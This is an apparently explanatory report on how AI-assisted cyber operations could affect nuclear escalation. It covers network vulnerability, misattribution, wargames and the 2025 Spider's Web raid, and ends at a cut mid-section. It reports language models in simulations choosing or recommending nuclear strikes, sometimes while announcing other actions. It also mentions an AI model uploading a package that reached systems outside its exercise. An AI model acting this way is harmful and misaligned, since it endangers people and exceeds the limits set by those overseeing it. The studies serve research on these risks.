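Suppose an attacker has a 10% chance of gaining access, a 40% chance of then finding a usable flaw, a 50% chance of producing the intended effect and a 50% chance of staying hidden. The overall chance of success is 1%, and it rises only to 2% if AI doubles the chance of finding a flaw. AI would make a much larger difference if it also helped with access, for example by finding a way in through a supplier.

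Lindsay expects that only nuclear powers are likely to attempt such an operation, because an attacker would want its own arsenal in case the operation failed. He thinks the most dangerous pairing is a small arsenal with weak cyber defences facing a stronger nuclear power with excellent hackers, such as North Korea facing the United States. But hacking ability is spreading quickly. AISI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro performs comparably to Claude Mythos 5* (2026) repeats an estimate from July that models anyone can download were four to seven months behind the best closed ones. Such models give smaller states and groups better tools, but they do not replace the years of intelligence work that Lindsay describes.

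He lists 21 ways in which cyber operations could contribute to nuclear escalation. He considers all of them very unlikely, and rates only four as plausible without many extra assumptions. Most involve confusion or error, but the one he finds most dangerous could happen between governments that reason rationally. In this "cyber commitment problem", country A has secretly disabled country B's nuclear command and wants to use its advantage to win concessions. If A reveals the intrusion, B will repair the network, but if A stays silent, B has no reason to back down.

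For example, suppose A and B dispute territory worth 100, and war would cost each of them 10. If both think they have an even chance of winning, each expects to gain 40 from fighting, so each would prefer any settlement that gives it more than 40. Now suppose A's secret raises A's estimate of its chance of winning to 80%, while B still expects an even chance. A will accept no less than 70 and B no less than 40, so no division of the 100 will satisfy both.

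A may also be wrong about its advantage, because B could have a backup that A never found. Lindsay lists such overconfidence as a separate danger. A could become overconfident if its AI system had succeeded in 12 out of 12 tests, even if none of the tests resembled B's network.

### Hubs and meshes

Scholars disagree about whether cyberattacks make nuclear use more likely. Some argue that governments would fire early if they feared for the safety of their nuclear command, while others note that real cyber operations have rarely made crises more violent. Schneider (2026) argues in *Cyber Operations and Nuclear Stability* that both groups have neglected the structure of the networks under attack.

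A network consists of nodes, such as radars and command posts, and the links between them. Percolation theory studies how networks fall apart as they lose nodes or links. A network may work almost normally until its losses pass a critical level and then break into isolated pieces. That level is higher for a network with many small nodes and several paths between them than for one that depends on a few hubs, which are nodes with many links.

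Two example networks each have 100 sites. In the first, one hub is linked to each of the other 99 sites, which have no other links. In the second, a mesh, the sites form a grid and each is linked to its four nearest neighbours. Opposite edges of the grid are joined, so no site is at an edge.

| | Hub network | Mesh |
|---|---|---|
| Number of links | 99 | 200 |
| Steps between two ordinary sites | 2 | about 5 on average |
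| Chance that ten random failures cut off any surviving site | 10% | about 0.5% |
| Effect of destroying the best-chosen site | all 99 others lose contact | the other 99 stay connected |

If the ten failures in the hub network include the hub, every surviving site is cut off. An attacker who knows which site is the hub can do the same by disabling that site alone. In the mesh, even an attacker who disables ten carefully chosen sites can cut off fewer than ten others. A very large mesh of this kind holds together until random failures have removed about 41% of its sites.

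The mesh costs more, is slower, and puts more people and machines in the chain of command. Governments that worry about unauthorised launches have good reason to let only a few command posts issue orders, even though this makes the network fragile.

A mesh also offers less protection if every site runs the same software, since an attacker could use one flaw to get into all of them. Schneider therefore recommends using different types of equipment, so that an attacker has to develop a separate method for each. If AI makes each additional method easy to develop, this variety will protect less than it used to, though it won't make access any easier.

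Schneider combines the shape of the network with whether nuclear and conventional forces share it:

| | A few large hubs with few paths | Many small nodes with many paths |
|---|---|---|
| Shared with conventional forces | Highest chance of inadvertent nuclear use | Highest chance of accidental nuclear use |
| Nuclear forces only | Highest chance of deliberate nuclear use | Most resistant to cyberattack, but least efficient and most expensive |

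If a purely nuclear network depends on a few hubs, an attacker knows it is hitting nuclear command and can expect a large effect, which makes a deliberate first strike more tempting. If conventional forces use the same hubs, an enemy may attack them to win a conventional battle and damage nuclear command unintentionally. If nuclear and conventional forces share a mesh network, no single attack does much harm, but the network is so complicated that its operators may not understand its faults.

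Real nuclear forces combine these structures. Early warning once depended on a few satellites used only for that purpose. Losing one was serious, but everyone knew what an attack on it would mean. Many more sensors now contribute, and AI can help fill the gaps in their data when some of them fail. But the sensors send their data to a small number of processing centres, which have become the new hubs.

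Hackers could try to shut down such a centre by cutting its power or cooling. Booz Allen's results suggest that AI could help them, but backup generators and manual controls should keep the outage short. Schneider reasons that a short outage would mainly help a country about to strike, so this weakness would encourage deliberate rather than inadvertent escalation.

Tampering with a component that many weapons share, such as a chip, could disable them all at once, but it would require years of secret work in the supply chain. Command posts are even more valuable targets because there are few of them and they have few links, but Schneider considers them the hardest to reach.

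Nobody has tested these hypotheses against cases of nuclear use. An attacker would also need to know the network's structure, which governments keep secret. AI agents that can explore a network on their own may make attackers more confident that they understand it, whether or not they do.

In Schneider's wargames, one of which had 580 players, uncertainty about cyberattacks made people cautious, while having their own cyber weapons often made them confident. In an interview for Texas National Security Review's *The Balance of Control and Vulnerability*, Schneider argued that this confidence is more dangerous than uncertainty. History offers few examples of wars that began inadvertently or by accident. Schneider also noted that no known cyberattack has had nuclear effects or led a state to use nuclear weapons.

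### Mistaking an intrusion for an attack

Acton is more worried that the victim might draw the wrong conclusion. He doubts that anyone could build a "kill switch" for a rival's nuclear command, since the rival could eventually find another way to send orders. At best, a cyberattack would act as a "pause button". But a government that finds an intruder in its network during a crisis can't be sure that an attack would only delay its orders.

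An intruder in a nuclear network may only be spying, but the same break-in can be used to copy data or to attack by altering or blocking it. Leaders may have to decide how to respond before analysts can work out what the malware does. Even if they are certain it is a spying tool, they may fear that it has revealed the locations of their mobile missiles. A country rarely learns whether its camouflage has fooled a satellite, but if it finds malware on a nuclear network, it knows that at least some of its defences have failed.

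Malware can also spread from a conventional network to a nuclear one. Acton notes that every nuclear power except Britain has aircraft, missiles or other delivery systems that can carry either nuclear or conventional weapons, so the networks behind them may be connected. The package that Claude Mythos 5 uploaded shows how easily software can reach unintended victims, since all 15 systems that installed it were outside the exercise.

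The victim may also blame the wrong country. In February 1998, while preparing to bomb Iraq, the United States discovered that someone had hacked its military networks. Richard Clarke, a White House official, recalled that the United States "assumed" Iraq was responsible. The hackers were teenagers from Canada, Israel and the United States. Capable AI models that anyone can download increase the number of possible culprits.

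If a nuclear system fails because of poor design or old parts, its operators may blame hackers, especially if they would otherwise be blamed themselves. Finding no intruder won't reassure a government that believes its rival can hide an attack perfectly. Acton warns that such fears could lead governments to let more officers launch without orders from the top, or to remove electronic locks from nuclear weapons in case hackers use the locks to block an authorised launch.

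A week of technology failures in November 2026 shows how hard it can be to establish a cause. *Tech outages are piling up, and AI is raising the stakes* (Associated Press, 2026) describes failures at Microsoft, JPMorgan Chase, Apple, the US National Security Agency (NSA) and the American air traffic system. The government and the companies found no evidence of a cyberattack or of a connection between the failures. The director of national intelligence blamed the NSA's outage, which looked like the work of hackers, on efforts to fix software flaws and keep hackers out.

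At the end of the month, Anthropic published an AI-discovered attack on some kinds of encryption designed to resist quantum computers. The same week, American officials urged a faster move away from older encryption because of separate, unpublished discoveries. *UK cyber agency confirms new encryption threat* (The Record, 2026) reported that the officials saw no "immediate and widespread threat". Outsiders can't tell what the unpublished work would make possible, and a government whose secrets leak may wonder whether someone has broken its codes or bribed its staff. Nobody has shown that the outages or the cryptographic discoveries are linked to nuclear systems.

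### False data in AI-assisted warning

Schneider considers attacks on data more likely than attacks that shut down a command centre, and more dangerous because they could cause accidental nuclear use. In the interview, she recalled working as a junior watch officer in South Korea, monitoring a screen for signs of a North Korean attack. When an alarming track appeared, a more experienced colleague explained that certain sensors tended to malfunction at that time of day. Schneider could then distrust the data from those sensors and believe the rest. She thinks that with today's many sensors and complex software, she would have to believe everything or nothing.

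Having many sensors normally protects against false data. If three independent sensors each have a 1% chance of giving a false alarm, the chance that all three do so at once is one in a million. But suppose a single AI program interprets all three, and there is a one-in-a-thousand chance that an intruder has made it report an attack. A false alarm that appears to come from all three sensors is then about a thousand times as likely. An officer who relies on the program's summary can't tell whether the sensors really agree or the program has been compromised. A display that shows one sensor's signal without passing it through the program would restore some of the protection.

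False data could also hide a real attack. Stuxnet did something similar on a smaller scale, showing plant operators normal readings while it damaged their centrifuges. Discovering a deception can be dangerous too, because officers who no longer trust their system may ignore a correct report that no missiles are coming.

Schneider observes that chatbots tend to make users confident in their answers, and worries that a corrupted AI system would create misplaced certainty. But she also reports that people have so far been very cautious about nuclear false alarms, especially when they suspect a cyber cause. AI might weaken that caution if officers come to regard it as more reliable than the equipment it replaced.

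### AI for the defender

The owner of a network can use the same AI to find and repair the network's flaws. The owner can examine the original code, run tests on a copy and work openly, none of which is easy for an attacker. Martin reported that Richard Horne, the NCSC's chief executive, said in November that AI "is enabling vulnerabilities to be found and fixed faster than ever".

Suppose a system has 20 flaws, any one of which would let an attacker in, and the attacker has a 30% chance of finding each. Without repairs, the attacker is almost certain to find at least one. If the owner searches first and has a 90% chance of finding and fixing each flaw, the attacker's chance of getting in falls to about 46%. If the owner's chance is 99%, the attacker's falls to about 6%. These figures assume that the two sides search independently. If they use similar AI models, they will tend to find the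 same flaws, which favours whoever searches first.

Attackers can use AI more freely than defenders. The NCSC's David Chismon argues that this imbalance will probably increase the number of attacks (reported in Martin, 2026, *AI is set to help cyber attackers much more than defenders*). The problem may be worse in nuclear command, where a faulty repair could disable a warning system or block an order, so owners have to test every change carefully. An attacker doesn't mind crashing the system unless it needs to stay hidden.

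Some defences don't depend on winning this race. Acton notes that when an American missile submarine is on patrol, only its crew knows where it is, so an intruder can't steal its location from a network on shore. He suggests that other countries stop tracking their own mobile launchers once the launchers have dispersed. Commanders would have less control over the launchers, but an AI agent searching their networks couldn't find the launchers' locations.

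Owners also can't be sure when they have fixed enough flaws. A search that finds no more shows only that the current model can't find any. GPT-5.6 Sol failed every attempt on AISI's hardest range, and its successor solved it in every completed run. Frequent repairs still help, because any change to a network may shut out an intruder who has been hiding there for years. Secret access is therefore a poor basis for a war plan in peacetime, but in a crisis, an attacker who expects to lose access soon has a reason to use it before then. Lindsay describes a similar pressure in wartime, when damage and emergency changes to the enemy's systems can make a carefully prepared cyberattack useless.

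## Wargames and survey experiments on escalation

Researchers use wargames and survey experiments to study whether leaders would rush to use secret access to a rival's nuclear network, or fire their own weapons because they feared losing control of them. In a wargame, players act as a country's leaders in an invented crisis. In a survey experiment, people answer the same questions after reading slightly different versions of a story. Some researchers now also have AI models play the leaders.

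### A cyber weapon against nuclear command

*Hacking Nuclear Stability* (Schneider, Schechter and Shaffer, 2023) reports the most direct test, a game played by 580 people in 115 teams at military colleges, universities and a nuclear weapons laboratory. Each team acted as the cabinet of a country whose neighbour had equal military, economic and nuclear strength. In the first scenario, the neighbour stirred up a revolt in a border region and declared the region its own. In the second, the neighbour invaded, mobilised its nuclear forces and was considering using them first.

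The organisers randomly assigned each team to one of four conditions. Some teams had a cyber weapon that would probably cut the neighbour off from its nuclear weapons for an unknown length of time. Others learned that the neighbour had such a weapon against them. A third group had both the weapon and the vulnerability, and a fourth had neither.

Rival theories predict different results. If fear of losing control makes leaders fire early, the teams with only the weakness should use nuclear weapons most. If uncertainty makes leaders careful, those teams should hold back. If the main danger is overconfidence, the teams with the cyber weapon should be the most aggressive.

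No team used nuclear weapons in the first scenario. In the second, 9% of teams used them, and all of those that did had the cyber weapon.

| | Weapon only | Weapon and weakness | Weakness only | Neither |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Put nuclear forces on alert (first scenario) | 41% | 38% | 28% | 28% |
| Used nuclear weapons (second scenario) | 21% | 11% | 0% | 0% |

These percentages are based on few teams. If the four groups were equal in size, each had about 29 teams, so about six of the teams with only the cyber weapon used nuclear weapons, as did about three of the teams with both. If the cyber weapon made no difference, the chance that all nine teams that used nuclear weapons would be in the half that had it is about one in 500. But the gap between six and three could easily be luck.

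The cyber weapon also encouraged other attacks. In the second scenario, 43 teams planned counterforce attacks on the neighbour's nuclear forces. Of these, 20 relied on the cyberattack, 19 combined it with air strikes or other physical attacks, and only four planned physical attacks without it. One team planned to disable the neighbour's command network, destroy its nuclear weapons with conventional strikes and then force it to surrender.

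A weapon that blocks retaliation makes striking first less damaging to the attacker (it lowers F in the first-strike inequality), so some of this behaviour was predictable. But players also overrated the weapon. The organisers described the weapon and the weakness in nearly the same words, with the same doubts about how long the effect would last, yet players tended to trust the weapon and play down the weakness. Over 30% of the teams without a cyber weapon still included one in their second plan.

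Teams held back because of their own vulnerability only while the crisis was mild. In the first scenario, 45% of the teams with only the weapon used it, about twice the share among teams that also had the vulnerability. In the second, 82% of the teams with only the weapon used it, as did 92% of those with both. Some players with both said they attacked the neighbour's network because they assumed their own was already compromised.

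### What fear of a weakness did

No team cited fear of a cyber weakness in its plan as a reason to use nuclear weapons. Among players whose teams had only the weakness, 60% in the first scenario and 48% in the second said it made them more restrained with nuclear weapons. This is good evidence against the idea that leaders fire at once when their command network is threatened.

The players' reasons for holding back are less comforting. Some doubted that their weapons would work, which is different from feeling safe. The weakness also threatened only to block their orders for a while, not to destroy their missiles, so they faced less pressure to "use them or lose them" than a country whose launchers are coming under attack.

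Many teams responded to the weakness by letting lower-ranking commanders launch nuclear weapons, or by automating the launch. One team that had both the weapon and the weakness ordered its commanders to retaliate with nuclear weapons for a nuclear attack or a successful attack on its command network, and planned to tell the neighbour about this order. A cyberattack that killed nobody could therefore have brought nuclear retaliation. Schneider and her co-authors rank such arrangements as the second danger in their results, after overconfidence.

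Schneider and colleagues deliberately made the cyber weapon stronger than any real one is likely to be. They reasoned that if even this weapon had no effect, weaker ones wouldn't either. This makes their finding about fear more convincing, because even a severe weakness didn't lead anyone to fire early. But a less reliable weapon might tempt fewer teams, so their finding about confidence is less convincing.

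The teams also had no live opponent and never saw the neighbour's reply to their plans, so the game couldn't show a spiral of mutual fear. It also left out allies and differences in strength. When the organisers asked how a stronger or weaker neighbour would have changed their plans, at least 40% of players said they would have used more cyber operations in either case.

Only 16% of the players described themselves as nuclear experts, though this may matter less than it seems. In The Record's interview *Wargames director Jackie Schneider*, Schneider said that cyber and nuclear experts play crises in much the same way and differ mainly in the details. Discussion within a team also affected play. One player acting as head of state reported that colleagues "overruled and impeached" them for wanting to use nuclear weapons.

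### When a survey and a game disagree

Surveys are cheaper than wargames and reach more people, but they may exaggerate the effect of a new weapon. In *Evidence of the unthinkable*, Reddie and Goldblum (2023) used both methods to test whether people become more willing to escalate when their country has "tailored" nuclear weapons, such as low-yield warheads or ones designed to produce an electromagnetic pulse. They used SIGNAL, an experimental wargame about nuclear-armed countries, and wrote survey scenarios that resembled situations in the game, including cyber operations and nuclear threats.

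Having tailored weapons made escalation more likely in the survey, but the effect was weaker in the game, perhaps because players have more to think about than the new weapon. Both methods suggested that people use low-yield weapons in place of high-yield ones. The study didn't concern AI, but it is a reason for caution about any survey in which people read one paragraph about a new technology and say what they would do.

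Traditional military wargames have the opposite weakness, because they are rich in detail but hard to repeat. Rautenbach (2025), in *Play to prevent*, gives the example of Proud Prophet, a 1983 American game that ended in a simulated nuclear exchange. It shocked the participants and helped turn American policy away from the belief that leaders could control nuclear escalation. But researchers can't tell from a single game which of its many features led to the exchange. Experimental wargames simplify the rules so that researchers can change one thing at a time and play many rounds.

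Rautenbach would like such games to test how AI advice affects nuclear decisions. He points to a tabletop exercise on AI in nuclear command by the Institute for Security and Technology, an American think tank. Such an exercise, a structured discussion of a scenario, can reveal dangers that planners have overlooked, but without a comparison group it can't measure how much AI changes the risk.

### Threats that a machine would carry out

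Some of Schneider's teams automated their nuclear weapons to protect their ability to retaliate. A government might also automate its weapons to make its threats more believable, since a launch wouldn't depend on a person who might hesitate. In *Out of the Loop*, Schwartz and Horowitz (2025) tested whether such threats work on the people being threatened. They surveyed 800 members of the British public in September 2023, about 1,060 more in February 2024, and 117 members of parliament (MPs) in October 2024.

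The MPs and members of the public all read a scenario in which Russia invades Estonia in 2030. At first, President Putin vaguely warned NATO not to use missiles or strike aircraft against his forces. Respondents then read a version in which he explicitly threatened a nuclear attack on Britain or other European countries if NATO did so. Humans kept control of the launch in one form of this threat, while in the other an AI system would launch automatically when Russian sensors detected NATO missiles or strike aircraft. The MPs read both forms, in random order, but members of the public read only one.

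In the first survey, the share of people who thought Russia would probably use a nuclear weapon if NATO ignored the warning rose from 35% after the vague threat to 56% after an explicit one. Support for using missiles and aircraft anyway fell from 54% to 45%. People put the chance of a Russian nuclear attack about 12 percentage points higher when a machine controlled the launch than when Putin kept control, and the share who strongly opposed defying the threat rose from 11% to 20%.

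Part of that difference may have come from the wording. The automated version in the first survey stated that a computer, rather than Putin, would make the final decision. When the second survey left that sentence out, automation still made the threat more believable, but its effect on people's willingness to back down was no longer statistically significant.

The MPs reacted less than the public did:

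| | Vague threat | Nuclear threat, human control | Nuclear threat, automated |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average estimate of the chance of a Russian nuclear attack if NATO defied the threat | 34.3% | 38.5% | 39.1% |
| Average opposition to defying the threat (seven-point scale) | 2.5 | 2.8 | 3.0 |
| Average estimate of the chance of an accidental launch | not given | 26.3% | 28.2% |

Automation didn't measurably change how likely the MPs thought an attack was, but it lowered their support for defying Putin by about nine percentage points, or ten to eleven people. Schwartz and Horowitz suggest that MPs may have felt less sure of their estimates when a machine was involved, or thought voters would more readily forgive them for backing down. In a later article, *Putting Armageddon on Autopilot*, Schwartz and Horowitz (2026) write that automated threats "were more credible", but for the MPs that is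 true only in comparison with the vague threat.

The surveys therefore suggest that a government could gain from automating its nuclear weapons, although seven of the nine nuclear powers have said that humans will keep control. The gain may be smaller in practice. Respondents read that British and American intelligence had confirmed the system was switched on, which a real government would find hard to prove to its enemies. In the scenario, Putin was also threatening nuclear war over conventional help for an ally. A threat to retaliate for an attack on Russia's own missiles would probably be more believable even without automation, so automation would add less.

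Expert opinion is more pessimistic than the game results. Schwartz and Horowitz cite a 2021 survey by Michal Onderco and Madeline Zutt, in which a large majority of 85 experts from around the world believed that emerging technologies such as AI increase the risk of inadvertent nuclear escalation. The experts could be right even though no team in Schneider's game fired out of fear, because a crisis can escalate in many other ways. But specialists read much the same theories, so their agreement is weaker evidence than if they had formed their views independently.

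### Language models as leaders

A language model can play hundreds of crises in the time a human team needs for one. *The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark* (Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues, 2026) summarises two early experiments from 2024, both co-authored by Schneider. Juan-Pablo Rivera and colleagues had several models run invented countries. Most of the models escalated, often suddenly, and in rare cases an arms race ended in nuclear use. Max Lamparth and colleagues compared models with national security experts in a crisis between the United States and China that included no nuclear options. The models could be more aggressive than the experts, and changes to the scenario altered their choices.

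In *AI Arms and Influence* (Payne 2026), a study from King's College London, GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash played 21 games, totalling 329 turns, as the leaders of two nuclear powers. On each turn, both sides announced an intended action and then secretly chose their actual one, which could differ from the one announced. The options ranged from surrender to all-out nuclear war.

At least one side used tactical nuclear weapons, meant for the battlefield, in 95% of the games. In 76%, at least one side threatened a strategic nuclear strike or went further. All-out nuclear war occurred three times, but a model deliberately chose it only once. The other two cases resulted from a rule that simulated accidents by sometimes replacing a chosen action with a more extreme one. No model chose any of the eight options for making concessions. When one side took a nuclear action, including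 a threat, the other side de-escalated only 25% of the time.

The rules help explain these results. The side that escalated more on a given turn gained territory, and a large enough lead won the game. This gave a model playing to win a good reason to escalate and almost none to make concessions. Payne also gave the models profiles based loosely on the Cold War, one of which described a leader with a high tolerance for risk.

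However, rules can't explain why models behaved differently in the same game. GPT-5.2 used tactical nuclear weapons in 17% of its appearances without a deadline and in all of its appearances with one. Only certain scenarios had deadlines, so other features of those scenarios may have caused part of the difference.

One of the deadline games shows how an attacker could miscalculate by counting on a rival's hesitation. GPT-5.2 mostly held back for 18 turns, and on the last turn Gemini predicted that GPT-5.2 would mobilise conventional forces. Instead, GPT-5.2 ordered several tactical nuclear strikes, which the accident rule turned into all-out war.

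Keay and Peters (2026) simulated a war over Taiwan in 2030 in *From Catastrophic Stability to Optimal Instability*, a study from the Heritage Foundation, a conservative American think tank. They ran each of four scenarios 100 times, with the language model GPT-5.1 playing both sides. In the basic scenario, the United States used nuclear weapons first in about 5% of runs and China did in about 15%, while 2% of runs ended in catastrophic escalation. When the United States had more nuclear weapons in the region, China's rate of first use fell to about 10%, and American victories rose from 21% to 35%.

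In another scenario, the United States began by attacking the Chinese invasion force with nuclear weapons. China used its own shorter-range nuclear weapons in about a quarter of the runs, and 13.7% ended in a general nuclear exchange. Keay and Peters conclude that the United States needs more nuclear weapons in the region and should think about when it might use them first.

The simulations only weakly support such a conclusion. With 100 runs each, a fall from 15% to 10% could occur by chance more than a quarter of the time. More runs would solve that problem, but they would only measure GPT-5.1's behavior more precisely. The researchers also gave the model their theory of escalation and data from a tabletop exercise with 15 participants. Because one model played both sides, neither side had a truly independent opponent that could surprise it.

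### The same model in different tests

Jensen and colleagues at the Center for Strategic and International Studies and the company Scale AI asked simpler questions of more models. They asked eight models what a country should do in 76 crises, with a choice between no escalation and the threat or use of conventional or nuclear force. The researchers varied which country the model was advising, added sentences to some versions of the questions, and asked every question five times. They collected about 380,000 answers, including those on other topics such as arms control.

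Every model recommended using nuclear weapons in less than 2% of the crises, but 8% to 22% of answers, depending on the model, recommended a nuclear threat. The models recommended a nuclear threat or nuclear use in 31% of answers for North Korea and 10% for the United States. Differences between countries may reflect their nuclear doctrines rather than bias, and some models cited China's promise not to use nuclear weapons first. Adding sentences about a threat to the country's survival and the option of a strategic nuclear strike raised one model's rate by eight percentage points, had a smaller effect on two others, and had no significant effect on the remaining five.

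Language can matter much more than that. In *Don't Want Your LLM to Recommend Nuclear Strike?* (Touchent, 2026), nine models advised a nuclear-armed country on the last move of a game against an opponent without nuclear weapons. The models were told to win and that there could be no retaliation. When the two sides were level, Claude Sonnet 4.6 launched a nuclear attack in 93% of runs in English and 17% in Japanese. When its side was already winning, it launched in 40% of runs in English and none in Japanese.

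Touchent also kept the prompt in English and told Claude which language to reason in. When Claude was already winning, it launched in 93% of runs when told to reason in English and 37% when told to reason in Japanese. The 93% is surprising because the rate with the English prompt was only 40% without any instruction about reasoning. Five of the nine models launched in most runs whatever the language.

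GPT-5.2 took part in three of these studies, with very different results:

| What GPT-5.2 faced | How often it chose to use nuclear weapons |
|---|---|
| A multiple-choice question about a crisis | under 2% of answers |
| A long game without a deadline | 17% of appearances |
| A game with a deadline | 100% of appearances |
| A final move against an enemy that couldn't retaliate | 93% to 100% of runs |

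Part of the gap arises because a long game offers many chances to use nuclear weapons. A model with a 2% chance of using them on each turn would have about a 33% chance of doing so at least once in 20 turns. Differences in the rules, instructions and scenarios presumably explain the rest. A single figure for how often "AI" uses nuclear weapons is therefore meaningless without a description of the test. GPT-5.2 is several versions old, and newer models may behave differently.

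### People compared with models

People and models both prepared for or threatened nuclear war much more often than they chose to fight one. In the second scenario of Schneider's game, 81% of teams put their nuclear forces on alert but only 9% used them. The models in the multiple-choice test made many more nuclear threats than attacks. These results fit a world in which nuclear weapons play a part in many crises and no leader uses them, although alerts and threats can alarm a rival.

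In these studies, a nuclear attack was also more tempting when the victim couldn't retaliate. In Schneider's game, only teams that might have been able to block the neighbour's retaliation used nuclear weapons, and most of those teams still held back. In Touchent's experiment, retaliation was impossible, and five models attacked in most runs even when they were already winning. People with a military advantage seem to have held to their moral objections to nuclear weapons more than those five models did, although the tests were too different for a precise comparison.

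The results conflict on whether nuclear threats work. British respondents became less willing to help Estonia after an explicit threat, while the models in Payne's games usually escalated further after nuclear threats and attacks. The rules of those games punished backing down, whereas the survey respondents lost nothing by saying they would do so. A real prime minister would be somewhere between the two, with a country to protect and the risk that a retreat might break up the alliance.

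Schneider doubts that language models can stand in for leaders. She told The Record that they can imitate how people talk about decisions without having the concerns behind them, so even a model whose answers mostly look human may sometimes use nuclear weapons early. She said computer models in 1960s wargames did something similar, because using nuclear weapons early was a way to win and the models didn't account for human suffering.

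Human players aren't perfect substitutes for real leaders either, because they don't face the consequences of a bad choice. This could distort the results in either direction. Players may take risks that a real leader wouldn't because nobody will die, but they may also stay calmer because they aren't exhausted and haven't lost any soldiers. No game can make players believe that their own missiles are being destroyed, which is when, in theory, the pressure to fire is greatest.

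Wargames with human players are still better evidence than simulations with AI models on whether a government would retaliate. Simulations are more useful for judging what advice a government might get if it consulted a model during a crisis. On 24% of the crisis questions that Jensen and colleagues asked five times, the same model recommended a nuclear threat or attack in some answers and a non-nuclear course in others. A leader who asked only once would not see this inconsistency.

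## Real attacks on nuclear forces and warning systems

Ukraine, which has no nuclear weapons, has attacked Russia's nuclear forces several times since Russia invaded in 2022. It has hit bombers that can carry nuclear weapons and radars that watch for nuclear missiles. India has struck air bases close to sites linked to Pakistan's nuclear arsenal, and unidentified drones have appeared over European bases thought to hold nuclear weapons. None of these events led to the use of nuclear weapons, and there is little evidence that AI was important in any of them.

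### The attack on Russia's bombers

On 1 June 2025, Ukraine's security service, the SBU, attacked Russian air bases with small drones in an operation it called Spider's Web. CSIS's *How Ukraine's Operation "Spider's Web" Redefines Asymmetric Warfare* describes the method. Over 18 months, Ukrainian agents smuggled about 150 drones and 300 explosive charges into Russia. They hid the drones in wooden cabins on cargo trucks and recruited Russian drivers, who didn't know what they were carrying, to park near the bases at set times. The SBU then opened the cabin roofs by remote control and launched 117 drones. The trucks blew up afterwards, so Russia couldn't examine the equipment.

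The drones cost $600 to $1,000 each and carried small charges, but they flew only a short distance, leaving air defences almost no time to react. Until then, distance had protected the bombers. Belaya, in Siberia, is more than 4,000 km from Ukraine, and Olenya, in the Arctic, is about 1,900 km away. According to Janes' *Operation Spiderweb* (2025), a fifth base was also a target, but the munitions meant for it exploded on the road.

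Ukraine didn't need AI to find the bombers, because they were parked at known bases, a weakness Wohlstetter had pointed out in 1958.

The SBU said it had hit 41 aircraft, including 34% of Russia's strategic cruise-missile carriers. Other estimates appear in Liang's *Russian Strategic Forces Suffer Twin Setbacks* (2025), OSW's *Ukraine deals blow to Russian strategic aviation* (2025), The Insider's *Operation Spiderweb* and Novaya Gazeta Europe's *NATO says Ukrainian drone operation destroyed 10 to 13 Russian planes* (2025), which quotes a NATO official.

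| Source | Estimate |
|---|---|
| SBU | 41 aircraft damaged or destroyed |
| NATO official, in Novaya Gazeta Europe | 40 damaged, of which at least 10 to 13 destroyed |
| American officials, in Liang | around 10 destroyed |
| Liang | 11 bombers and a cargo plane destroyed |
| OSW | 12 bombers and a cargo plane destroyed or damaged |
| The Insider | 15 destroyed on satellite images, up to 23 on drone footage |

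Part of the gap comes from counting damaged aircraft together with destroyed ones. Satellite images can also miss a small hole in a wing. Tochnyi, an open-source research group, found that Russia had also cleaned up the parking areas and moved in replacement aircraft. The satellite counts are therefore closer to a minimum than a full tally, but they don't support the claim that Ukraine destroyed 41 aircraft.

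Seven of the 11 bombers in Liang's count were Tu-95MS aircraft, which the New START treaty classed as strategic nuclear weapons. Russia had about 52 of them, so it lost roughly 13%. It can't easily replace them because the Tu-95MS is no longer in production. But the attack didn't hit Russia's submarines or land-based missiles, and Russia could still have destroyed any country that attacked it.

### What AI did in the raid

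The SBU said that some drones lost their signal and "switched to performing a mission using artificial intelligence along a preplanned route", according to Firstpost's *Ukraine releases new footage of daring AI drone strikes* (2025). OSW repeated the claim of AI guidance and called the raid the first mass use of such weapons. But following a preplanned route doesn't require AI in the modern sense. The drones used ArduPilot, a free autopilot program popular with hobbyists, which keeps an aircraft stable and flies it between preset points.

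The drones may have used image-recognition software to identify the bombers. Ukrainian planners studied old Soviet bombers in a museum to find their weak points, such as fuel tanks. CSIS thinks they probably used the same material to train the software, but acknowledges that nobody has publicly confirmed this. CEPA's *Ukraine Attack the Spider's Web Still Needs Humans* also found no direct evidence of it.

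The evidence for human control is much stronger. Pilots in Ukraine controlled the drones through Russia's mobile phone networks. In UNN's *Head of the SBU revealed some details*, SBU head Vasyl Maliuk said each operator had a specific aircraft to hit and a model of the terrain to study. A report from about that time, quoted in the Institute for the Study of War's *Ukraine says the drones that hit Russian aircraft used AI*, found that neither side was yet using AI drones on a large scale.

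AI could make a similar attack harder to stop. Russia might have defeated this one by cutting mobile service around its bases, but that wouldn't work against drones that can find a bomber without a signal. Such drones would also need fewer pilots, so an attacker could launch many more at once.

AI could also have helped exploit a leak that came to light a few days before the raid. Liang reports that military contractors had been sending documents, including blueprints for missile silos and bunkers, through a public Russian procurement website. The news organisations Danwatch and *Der Spiegel* said they had studied two million documents from the site. A person reading one per minute would need about 16 years of full-time work to finish. Language models could sort through them far faster, and a hostile intelligence service could use the results to plan attacks on the silos.

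### How Russia responded

Russia's defence ministry said bases in five regions had been attacked and admitted damage in two of them, Murmansk and Irkutsk (Ahmad, 2025, *Untangling the Spider's Web of Ukraine*). President Trump said Putin had told him "very strongly" that Russia would have to respond. Keith Kellogg, Trump's envoy for Ukraine, warned that the risk rises when a country attacks part of an opponent's nuclear forces, "because you don't know what the other side's going to do" (bne IntelliNews, *Ukraine's Operation Spiderweb destroyed fewer Russian bombers than claimed*).

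Russia followed the raid with record drone and missile attacks on Ukraine, according to Harvard Gazette's *Why U.S. should be worried about Ukrainian attack on Russian warplanes* (2025). Russia was already bombing Ukraine heavily, so how much of this was retaliation is unclear. CEPA adds that peace talks resumed just after the raid and that Russia's position in them didn't change.

In October 2025, Russian security agencies said that Ukraine's foreign partners had supervised the Spiderweb operation and that it had done no significant harm. The SBU called these statements excuses (Interfax-Ukraine, *SBU dismisses Russian 'Spiderweb' operation claims as cover for battlefield failures*, 2025). Russia gave itself a reason to widen the war by blaming foreign partners, but also a reason not to by playing down the damage. A government that wants to avoid escalation can make restraint easier by denying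 that it lost much, though this denial would be far less plausible if an attack had destroyed half of its missile submarines.

### Strikes on warning radars

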